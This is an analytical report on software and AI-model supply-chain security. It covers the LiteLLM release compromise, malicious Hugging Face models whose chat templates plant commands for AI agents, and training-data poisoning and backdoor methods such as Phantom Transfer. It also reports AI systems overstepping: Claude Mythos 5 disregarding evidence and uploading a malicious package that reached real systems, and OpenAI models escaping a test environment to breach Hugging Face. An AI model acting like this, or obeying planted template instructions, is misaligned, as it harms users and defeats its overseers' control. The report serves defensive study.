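*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the trouble to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it.

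On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The agents needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave full control of every repository and allowed sensitive actions without a second login factor. The attacker used it to collect more credentials, including tokens belonging to two engineers.

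The attacker next tried to make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository. The company allowed very few people to approve changes to that system, and this rule stopped the attacker at first, even though the attacker already held several stolen identities. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change.

Publishing the result needed two more approvals. Normally an engineer starts a release, and a special account on a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. To allow more frequent releases, the company had relaxed the rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

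A thief with only two engineers' tokens could not have satisfied the rule before it was relaxed. But Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to weaken or remove the device requirement anyway. They believe the attacker used separate tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit logs.

Requiring two approvals doesn't ensure that two people approve. The second approval adds little if one break-in yields both credentials, just as two layers of checks add less than their separate scores suggest when they miss some of the same problems. A physical device is better because an attacker who steals a token from a server still doesn't have the device. The rule needs the same protection, because if one administrator can switch it off alone, an attacker can defeat it with one stolen credential. An organisation could require two people to approve any change to the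 rule, and alert everyone whenever it changes.

SLSA's newer source track would make some of this visible to customers. It records whether branch protection (the setting that enforces review) was active, whether a change met the review requirements, and which identities took part. This record could have shown that someone had disabled the restrictions on LiteLLM's repository. It would have helped less with the two engineers' tokens, because both identities were genuine.

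The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and froze it on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, at 13:23. Copies in its registry of ready-to-run images stayed up until 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within roughly four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to. Martin found no organisation that had publicly confirmed a breach, and one organisation can account for many downloads, so the number of victims is unclear.

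LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had built, signed and published the malicious version. The company replaced its signing key two days later, and in November it began signing without a stored key. This removes one thing an attacker could steal, but it would not have prevented the October release, because the release system signed the malicious version and the attacker did not need to steal the key.

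### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since someone with control of a particular key or identity signed it. A level 2 build record adds the repository and build service, and a level 3 record adds good evidence that no other build interfered. None of this establishes that the rightful owner controlled the key or identity, that the source was sound, or that a model behaves well. If a developer unknowingly trains a backdoor into a model and signs it, every check on the signature will pass. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors.

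Signatures are still worth having because they stop impostors and expose any change to a file between the supplier and the customer. An attacker therefore has to take over the release process itself, which is harder, though two attackers did so within six months. The hash, the signature and the attestation can then all come from the compromised system, so checking all three gives a customer no more protection against this kind of attack than checking one.

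Independent rebuilding avoids that dependence. A rebuilder is a separate organisation that builds the same source code on its own computers and publishes the result. Customers can install that version, or compare it with the original if the build process gives identical files each time. TanStack's official source was clean and the attacker added the malware at publication, so a rebuild would not have contained it.

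The two attacks would have fared differently against the main checks:

| Check | TanStack, May 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature or attestation | Passed | Passed |
| Expected source repository | Passed | Would probably have failed, given a build record |
| Level 3 isolation | Would have blocked the route | Little effect, since the attacker redirected the release system |
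| Two approvals per release | No such rule | Passed with two stolen tokens |
| Rebuild from the official source | Would have differed | Would probably have differed |

Rebuilding does best in the table, partly because of choices the attackers made. The owner's token also gave LiteLLM's attacker access to the official repository. If the attacker had put the malicious code there, an honest rebuilder would have reproduced it, and the two versions would have matched. Rebuilding therefore works best alongside careful review of the source code.

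Rebuilding packages for comparison also takes time and money. Somebody has to maintain a second build system, which attackers may target, and many projects would first have to make their builds reproducible. Customers benefit only if they wait for the comparison. The malicious LiteLLM package was on PyPI for less than two hours, so a rebuild that finished the next day would have protected only people who had delayed installing it. For packages that run with access to valuable credentials, the wait seems worthwhile, especially since many organisations already delay new releases for other reasons.

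For models, the remedy covers only part of the chain. Cesarano and Monperrus note that converting a model from one file format to another normally gives the same output each time. An outsider could therefore repeat the conversion from the original weights and detect a substitution made during packaging. Rebuilders could check the training software in the same way, but not the training run, even if they could afford to repeat it.

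## Checking packages and models taken from outside

Even when a package or model has a valid signature, the customer has to decide whether to accept it. A careful organisation lists each outside component, fixes its version, restricts the file formats it accepts, scans the files and runs them on an isolated machine first. It may also wait some days before accepting any new release.

### From inventory to isolation

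An organisation cannot check components it doesn't know it has, so the procedure starts with an inventory of packages, models and datasets, including indirect dependencies. When news of a bad release breaks, staff can use the inventory to look up at once whether they have it, but they can't tell from the inventory itself whether a component is malicious.

The next step is to fix the version of every dependency and verify its hash, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. Otherwise a computer may download the newest version each time it runs a program. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis of add-ons for AI agents, describes a demonstration of this danger by SafeDep researchers in January 2026. In their scenario, an author publishes a harmless script that names a package but no version. A reviewer rightly approves it, since no malicious file exists yet. The author later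 publishes a malicious version of the package, and the unchanged script downloads and runs it. Fixing the version would prevent this attack and takes almost no effort, but it offers no protection if the approved version was already malicious.

Restricting file formats removes some places where code can be hidden. Pickle, the Python format developers have long used to save models, can contain code, while Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the weights and a description of them. But a downloaded model is usually a folder, and a rule about the format of the weights doesn't cover the other files in it, which may include settings, templates and Python programs.

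Scanners search files for known malware and suspicious instructions, but they only work on files they can read. The Next Web (2026) describes malicious pickle files that got past Hugging Face's scanner because the attackers used a type of compression it could not handle. Hugging Face has since worked with the security companies JFrog and Wiz to improve its scanning.

A clean scan for malicious code is no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor in its weights, because such a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, not code. A defender has to test how the model behaves to check for one.

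Staff can load a component on an isolated machine and watch for unexpected programs, file access and network connections. The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests recording which functions the model's software normally calls, so that monitoring can later flag departures from that pattern. Testing in isolation misses code that waits for a certain date or victim, and it reveals a backdoor only if someone happens to supply the trigger.

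Some of these checks are now built into developers' tools. For example, version 12 of npm's installer blocks packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows them, according to Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026). Malicious code in a package can still run later, when a program uses the package. GitHub has also launched a firewall for npm that can block a download based on the package's malware warnings, known vulnerabilities, attestations, install scripts or age, according to The Hacker News's *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026).

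### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. By the next day the models had been downloaded 2,428 times, as Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so the number of victims may be much lower than the title suggests.

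All five used GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains the weights and a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template can add text that never appears in the chat window.

In the larger campaign, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, the attacker uploaded two models with a Windows program hidden after the weights. The program would give the attacker remote control of a computer. Software for running GGUF models reads only the parts of the file listed in the header, so both models worked normally and the hidden program did nothing.

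Days later, on 26 November, the attacker rewrote both templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command to unpack and start the hidden program. A user still had to copy and run the command, but could not see that it came from the template.

Anyone who had checked the templates before that date would have found no trigger. But the hidden program was already there, and a defender could have found it without recognising any malware, by comparing the file's actual length with the length its header implied. Antivirus software was less reliable because the attacker had put half a megabyte of filler after one copy of the program, which defeats scanners that read only the last few kilobytes. The attacker had also compressed the other copy, which removed any recognisable patterns.

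Safetensors would have blocked the program, because its loader rejects any file with extra data at the end. It would not have prevented the template attack, since models in that format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

Pinning the model to one version would also have helped. GGUF keeps the template inside the model file, so any change to the template changes the file's hash. Users who stayed on the earlier version had a dormant program on disk and a harmless template, while those who updated got the complete attack. A waiting period would help only if it restarted with each update. If it ran from the day the model first appeared, the attacker could wait for it to end before changing the template.

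The other campaign, timdedid, relied on the template alone. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script, aimed at any AI agent with command-line access. To the user this would look just like a backdoor in the weights, but it is far easier to find because a reviewer can read the template. Malspark's free tool can also rebuild the file without the template, leaving the weights unchanged.

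Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this rate may understate the risk because the scan could count only models that were online that day and did not test for learned backdoors. All five were still available when Düzgün wrote, so the hub's own checks had not removed them.

### AI agents as uploaders

Two days before Malspark's scan, JFrog found malicious models that an AI agent had built and published on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. A new account uploaded a credential-stealing program disguised as a small Llama model. Fourteen seconds later the agent tested it on its own machine, and the program posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. From the leak, JFrog learned that the agent was ARTEX, an AI tool for carrying out attacks, running on GPT-5.4.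 Nobody has identified the person directing it.

About five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights. A scanner looking for malicious pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The malicious code was in accompanying Python files, which run only if the user permits the model to run its own code. Leaving that permission off would have stopped the attack. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

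Another AI-made component reached the public by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a security exercise. The model was instructed to break into a fictional company and told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It found a document with instructions for the company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model gave its malicious package that name, expecting the fictional company to install it.

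PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. One company's scanner leaked credentials during the installation, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. An isolated machine should therefore hold no credentials that work anywhere else.

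Anthropic had first described the incident as closer to an operational failure, but in September it concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned with a bias and disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

Customers who download a model also rely on the hub to deliver the file its publisher uploaded. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in its data-processing software and run code on one of its machines. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment.

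Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later reported that the agents accessed no customer content except solutions to cybersecurity challenges in five datasets.

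The assurance for packages and container images is stronger than for models, because every package and image file was checked, while for models the assurance is only that no evidence of tampering was found. A customer who recorded a model's hash before July can find out whether that model has changed by comparing the recorded hash with the current file's hash.

The breach began with a dataset, which many organisations would admit with fewer checks than a program. Loading a dataset can run code that comes with it, so datasets need the same isolation as packages and models.

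### Waiting for someone else to find the problem

A cooldown makes an installer ignore any release younger than a set age. Cooldowns have spread quickly. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies automatically, adopted a three-day default in summer 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers popular projects up to April, before that change. Among configurations with a general delay, 64.3 per cent set it to seven days.

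A wait is easy to apply but also easy to misconfigure. Tanaka and colleagues found one project that had misnamed the setting and so had no delay. Nesbitt reports that the latest versions of npm and pnpm, another JavaScript installer, now stop with an error on an unrecognised setting.

The evidence for waiting comes mainly from past attacks. William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten attacks and found that eight had exposure windows of less than a week, according to Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Even a one-day wait would have avoided the short-lived malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026.

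Ten attacks is a small sample, and it probably makes the method look better than it is, because it can include only attacks that someone has discovered. Attackers can also adapt. ActiveState, which sells a rival approach, quotes a warning from the monitoring firm Datadog that patient attackers may keep their malware inactive until the wait is over. Detection that relies on seeing the malware act would then fail, but a scanner that reads the code could still find it.

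An attacker could also get around a waiting period by adding a malicious file to a release that is already old and trusted. PyPI knew of no confirmed attack of this kind, but it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (SC Media, *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks*, 2026).

*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company gate that blocks packages during their first week after release. It refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases. Because the gate doesn't inspect packages, it protects the company only if somebody else finds the malware and the registry removes it during that week.

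In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait before installing a new release use everyone else as unpaid testers. Those who set no delay install the bad release, suffer the attack and raise the alarm, and those who waited benefit. He argues that the system could not sustain itself if everyone waited.

Whether he is right depends on how the malware is detected. Suppose victims discover a malicious release two days after the first installations. If everyone waits seven days to install it, the discovery comes on day nine and the wait has protected nobody. But if a scanner finds the malware two days after publication, without anyone having to install it first, everyone who waits seven days is safe, however many people wait.

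The original proposal's author, apparently Woodruff, replied when carlana posted Paterson's essay on the discussion site Lobsters. He accepted that waiting is a form of free-riding but said that it relies on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. Scanning companies had detected the malware in recent attacks, including the one on LiteLLM in March. Users had also been harmed, but the discovery had not depended on that harm.

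The Mythos 5 package supports this reply, since all 15 installers were apparently scanners and PyPI removed it without any ordinary user falling victim. But this was a favourable case because the package had a new name that no real project depended on, so few ordinary users had any reason to install it. When an attacker takes over a popular package, scanners and users receive it at the same moment. Users downloaded the October LiteLLM release in large numbers before its removal, despite all the companies watching PyPI.

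So the free-rider objection is weaker than it first appears, but it does show that waiting depends on scanners continuing to examine new releases and registries acting on their reports. An organisation that waits seven days is relying on other people's monitoring, which it may neither control nor pay for. Another participant in the Lobsters discussion pointed out that waiting can also help those who don't wait, because an attack that reaches fewer people is less profitable.

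Paterson instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry would hold every new release for a few days and let scanners and volunteers examine it before offering it to the public. Debian, a free operating system, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. It would also cover one-off installations, which easily bypass a delay set for a single project. Large organisations have gaps too. OpenAI, for example, had only partly deployed its own waiting period when the TanStack attack reached it.

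Woodruff agreed that a queue is the better design but thought it would be harder to achieve, because registries would have to decide which urgent releases could skip it. This would be a lot of work for PyPI, which lets anyone publish. Paterson suggested charging companies for faster review.

Urgent releases are also the main problem for cooldowns. Waiting seven days to install a security fix leaves the flaw open for another week, and the fix itself may have shown attackers where to look. One participant on Lobsters gave the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, whose fix nobody should have delayed installing.

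Dependabot and two other tools can now skip the wait when someone publishes a security advisory. This deals with well-known flaws, but many fixes arrive without an advisory. An attacker who could get a false advisory published might also persuade people to install malware early. An organisation can reduce that risk by requiring a person to approve each exception and by still scanning and isolating the release.

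A default wait of three to seven days, with exceptions for security fixes, seems sensible for most packages, but it helps less with models. A delay gives scanners time to find malicious code, yet the Mir2k files stayed on Hugging Face for days with a program hidden inside them. Waiting a week also doesn't make a model with a backdoor in its weights any less dangerous.

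## Checking training data for planted behaviour

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Since malware scanners cannot find the resulting backdoor, developers try to find the harmful examples before training. Customers who download a finished model cannot do this, but anyone who fine-tunes one can at least check the data they add.

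### From source records to planted samples

Developers start by recording where each piece of data came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping a stable address and the time of collection for each web page, and recording which model wrote each example of synthetic data (text written by models). Some datasets hold only web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change the content before the developer downloads it. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, gives the image collection LAION-400M as an example. Developers can detect changed content by hashing every entry.

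The data then goes into write-once storage, where people can add files but cannot alter them. Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to approve any change to a dataset and the hashes to be checked regularly. OWASP adds separate storage areas, open only to staff who need them, and alerts for suspicious edits, such as those made outside office hours. These measures protect data only after collection, so if a web page was already poisoned when the developer collected it, write-once storage will keep the poisoned version.

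Developers usually clean, cut and combine data before training. They should log each step so that an investigator can work out which one let planted data in.

Filters can work well against crude attacks. Some look for words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset, and others use a language model to judge each example. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tried both kinds on a standard test dataset in which the poisoned examples contain the nonsense word "BadMagick", and both caught every poisoned example.

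An attacker who can weaken the filters does not need to disguise poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne write that an attacker could replace a filter with a worse one or poison the data that the developer uses to train it. They recommend requiring several approvals for every change to a filter and keeping a log that nobody can edit. They also suggest dividing the filters among separate teams so that few insiders know the whole system, though they concede that this slows the work and may produce worse filters.

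Finally, developers can plant known-bad samples and check that the filters remove them. A sudden rise in misses suggests that someone has tampered with a filter. Measuring a very low miss rate this way takes many samples. A filter that misses 1 in 1,000 bad samples would still catch all of 500 planted ones about 60 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent, a developer needs about 3,000 planted samples with no misses. The result applies only to the kinds of poison the developer planted.

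### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained the largest on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

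The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the 13-billion-weight models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest ones. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Gibberish is a fairly mild harm, and the evidence on worse behaviour is thinner. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But to poison fine-tuning, an attacker needs access to a much smaller and usually private dataset. In pre-training they tested only gibberish and a switch from English to German, so their work doesn't show that 250 web pages would make a model write insecure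 code.

They also did not test whether the backdoors survive a commercial model's safety training. In a small simulation, they took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia, an open model, and weakened greatly in GPT-3.5-turbo after 50 to 100 examples. This is encouraging, but they knew which behaviour to train away, and they note that earlier work found backdoors surviving safety training in larger models.

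### What a 99.9 per cent filter would achieve

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to work out how good a filter has to be. They assume 1,150 tokens per document, or about 287,000 tokens in total. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to publish 1,000 times as many, which is 250,000 documents or about 287 million tokens. They then consider a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights and 20 training tokens per weight. Its training corpus would be 100 trillion tokens, of which the attacker would need to supply 0.00029 per cent.

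The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on one assumption:

| Assumptions | Poisoned tokens needed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---:|---:|
| No filter | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| Filter removes 99% | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| Filter removes 99.9% | 287 million | 0.00029% |
| As above, with 1,680 tokens per document | 420 million | 0.00042% |
| Filter removes 99.9%, and the attacker needs a constant share | 160 billion | 0.16% |

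The fourth row uses the average document length that Souly and colleagues report, which barely changes the result. The last row drops the assumption that 250 documents are enough at any scale. The hypothetical corpus is almost 400 times as large as the biggest one they tested, and nobody knows whether the number stays constant at that scale. If the attacker had to match the share of poisoned data that worked on the 13-billion-weight models, the requirement would be over 500 times Banerjee and Aarne's figure.

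Banerjee describes Pravda, a Russian network of about 150 websites that has published millions of articles aimed at AI companies' web crawlers. An operation of that size could publish 250,000 documents, but not the roughly 95 million that the last row implies. Banerjee found no good evidence that Pravda's articles have entered training data and changed how models behave.

The calculation also treats every poisoned document as equally likely to be caught. An attacker who finds one style of document that passes the filter can produce more in the same style, and then 250 might be enough again. On the other hand, 250,000 similar documents might be easier to notice than 250.

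Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that they also simplify by assuming the filter never removes clean data. Draganov and colleagues' word filter wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of clean examples, and their AI judge flagged 7.8 per cent. They built these filters for small fine-tuning datasets, so the rates may not carry over. But at 3.6 per cent, a filter would discard 3.6 trillion clean tokens from the imagined corpus, over 12,000 for every poisoned one. People could not review that much text by hand, and losing it could make the model worse.

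A filter still forces the attacker to do far more work, but only if the poisoned data contains something the filter can recognise. Researchers have found several ways to plant behaviour with examples that look harmless.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the original experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. When the animal was a wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent.

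The effect is fragile. It fell to about 13 per cent when Nief and colleagues tested the student without the standing instructions it had seen during training. They had used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The trait transferred poorly when the add-on was very small or very large, and not at all when they trained every weight. The teacher and student also generally have to start from the same base model, so a developer who has recorded which model wrote each example can set aside text from models that share a base with the one being trained.

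Adding clean data, a seemingly sensible precaution, can make planted behaviour worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

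Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the task with the name, so the student has no reason to connect German with the name in particular. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. They express this in a simple model, where L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger:

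**L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))**

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76.

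A developer who tested a supplier's data by training a small model on it alone could approve a dataset that becomes dangerous in the full mixture. Clarke and colleagues showed this only in small models, and the clean data had to resemble the poison. When they replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. They also saw transfer when they trained every weight of a model other than the one Nief and colleagues mainly used, but it later faded in most runs.

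### Inductive backdoors

A model can also infer a behaviour that never appears in its training data. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as liking Wagner and being born in Austria. No single fact identified him, but the model took on his persona. According to Clarke and colleagues, adding 3,000 benign examples made the persona appear only when a prompt contained a trigger.

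In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to act like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first. They call this an inductive backdoor because neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the data, and the model drew both from what it had already learned about the films.

Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors, but Draganov and colleagues have since had some success. They gave an AI judge a description of how the attack worked and what it aimed at, and the judge flagged every poisoned example in the Hitler dataset and in another built around Israeli dishes. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 clean examples. A real defender would rarely know so much in advance. Still, a reader could notice what the 90 facts have in common if they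 looked at them together.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues designed Phantom Transfer to work when the teacher and student are different models. They told Google's Gemma-3 to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving very short answers to ordinary requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that an AI judge rated as favourable to it. The remaining answers looked like training in brevity. In one example, the answer to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit is "59°".

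The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on this data and asked it to name its favourite leader, country and so on. After clean training, models almost never chose the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 did so after training on poisoned data that had first gone through different defences:

| Defence applied to the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Remove a random 10% (control) | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
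| AI judge that knows the attack and target | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

The judges and word filters caught at most 6 per cent of the poisoned examples for any target, about the same rate at which they flagged clean ones. Of the 11 defences the team tried, only a classifier trained on real poisoned examples eliminated any of the preferences, and only the one for Stalin. The team also made a version with a trigger, in which models favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan.

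Most of the datasets in the Phantom Transfer experiments were entirely poisoned, and the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A mixture with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker would therefore probably have to supply much of a fine-tuning dataset, as a data contractor might, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred documents. The difference may arise because each of their documents showed the trigger and the behaviour openly, while each Phantom Transfer example carries only a faint trace. If so, attackers often need much more poison to evade a filter. Inductive backdoors are a worrying exception, since 90 examples were enough.

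The planted behaviour was also only a preference, and the team did not formally test whether human readers would notice anything odd.

### Defences that work during training

Two newer defences try to limit what the model learns from suspect data instead of inspecting the text. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the student model when its predictions drift from the original model's. The penalty stays at full strength for the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero, so the student can still learn the task.

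They tested this on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. With number lists, ordinary training raised the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and the penalty cut this to 0.2. With worked mathematics problems, the penalty cut the increase from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students still improved at mathematics by an average of 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Results varied between models, and Llama-3-8B improved by 7 points less with the penalty than without it.

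A developer can use this penalty without knowing what the hidden trait is, but using it won't reveal the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can. The developer takes several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same teacher, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. The skills learned differ from task to task, but a trait of the teacher should change the weights in much the same way every time. The method looks for that common change by discounting changes that vary between datasets.

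The developer can then exaggerate the common change to see what it does. When Egan and colleagues did this, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the right amount of the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. They tested the method on one model with 7 billion weights and left backdoors to future work. A trait that appears only with a trigger could be harder to find, because the method relies on the trait being consistent across datasets.

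### Did public text poison DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4?

Banerjee and Aarne report that data poisoning has already happened outside the laboratory. They say that in 2025 Pliny the Liberator, whose posts reportedly gave Grok 4 its accidental "!Pliny" backdoor, backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by putting malicious text in public code repositories. Their only source is a post that Pliny co-wrote, and they did no tests themselves. The claim is also in tension with a footnote in a separate essay, where Banerjee writes that Pliny might have been secretly poisoning public repositories but that Banerjee knows of no evidence for it.

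The essay's example is the Grok 4 case, but Banerjee doesn't show which of Pliny's posts were in the training data, or compare the model with a version trained without them. A model could also find the posts by searching the web while answering, with no backdoor in its weights.

Both stories are plausible, given how few documents Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor a model. But without the training records or controlled tests, neither is firm evidence that public text has backdoored a commercial model. The claim of a deliberate attack on DeepSeek R1 is the weaker of the two.

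### Tracing an alarm to its source

Records of training data remain useful after a filter has failed. Suppose a deployed coding model starts to write insecure code whenever a certain variable name appears. The developer can search the stored data for that name, see where the matching documents came from and which filters passed them, and list every other model trained on the same source. Banerjee and Aarne expect this search to be easier than filtering, because the developer now knows what to look for. If the developer retrains the model, they can then leave out that source instead of starting again with entirely new data.

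For cases where nobody knows the trigger, Banerjee suggests running the whole stored dataset through the trained model and watching for misbehaviour. This would be expensive, and it works only if the trigger is in the data and nobody has altered the stored copy. It could find a planted variable name, but it might well miss the year 1984, the trigger in the Terminator experiment.

The records also have to cover the data used to train the base model. Cursor could trace a problem in Composer 2 through the data it added itself, but would need Moonshot's help to search the data behind Kimi K2.5, the model Composer 2 is built on.

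Searching the text would help little with subliminal learning. The 5,000 lists of numbers written for Michael contain no German words. But if the developer had recorded which model wrote each example, and under what instructions, it could find all 5,000 at once.

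## Testing the finished model for planted behaviour

Filters miss some poisoned data, and a customer who downloads finished weights usually has no training data to filter. Developers and customers can still examine the model itself. Behavioural testing means sending the model requests and judging its answers. Internal inspection means studying its weights or its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a request.

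Behavioural testing needs only the ability to send requests, so a company that rents a model over the internet can do it. The work consists of running the requests and judging the answers. If a request produces a bad answer, others can try to reproduce it, but if none does, the tester knows only that those requests didn't reveal a problem.

Inspection needs the weights, so only the developer and people who download open models can do it. It usually produces a clue, such as a suspicious phrase or an odd pattern in the activations, and someone then has to check whether it leads to bad behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running both behavioural tests and inspection automatically on every checkpoint, though they warn that a comprehensive audit of a very large model takes a lot of computing power. They also expect inspection to find many backdoors that behavioural tests miss, but the evidence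 since then is mixed.

### The chance of meeting a trigger

Suppose that a share p of natural requests contains a backdoor's trigger, and a developer tests the model on n requests drawn at random from the same kind of use. Then:

**chance of meeting the trigger at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If one request in a million contains the trigger, 100,000 test requests have about a 9.5 per cent chance of including it. A service that handles ten million requests a day receives it about ten times.

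| Requests that contain the trigger | Chance that 100,000 tests meet it | Average occurrences a day in ten million requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 in ten million | 1% | 1 |
| None (a secret phrase) | 0% | 0 until the attacker uses it |

The developer would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the one-in-a-million trigger at least once. Somebody would also have to recognise the bad answer. If the backdoor adds subtle flaws to code and reviewers notice only half of them, the original 100,000 tests have less than a 5 per cent chance of exposing it.

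More testing of this kind won't reveal planted behaviour triggered by a secret phrase that never occurs in natural requests. Monitoring can first detect the phrase when the attacker sends it, because it doesn't appear in live traffic before then.

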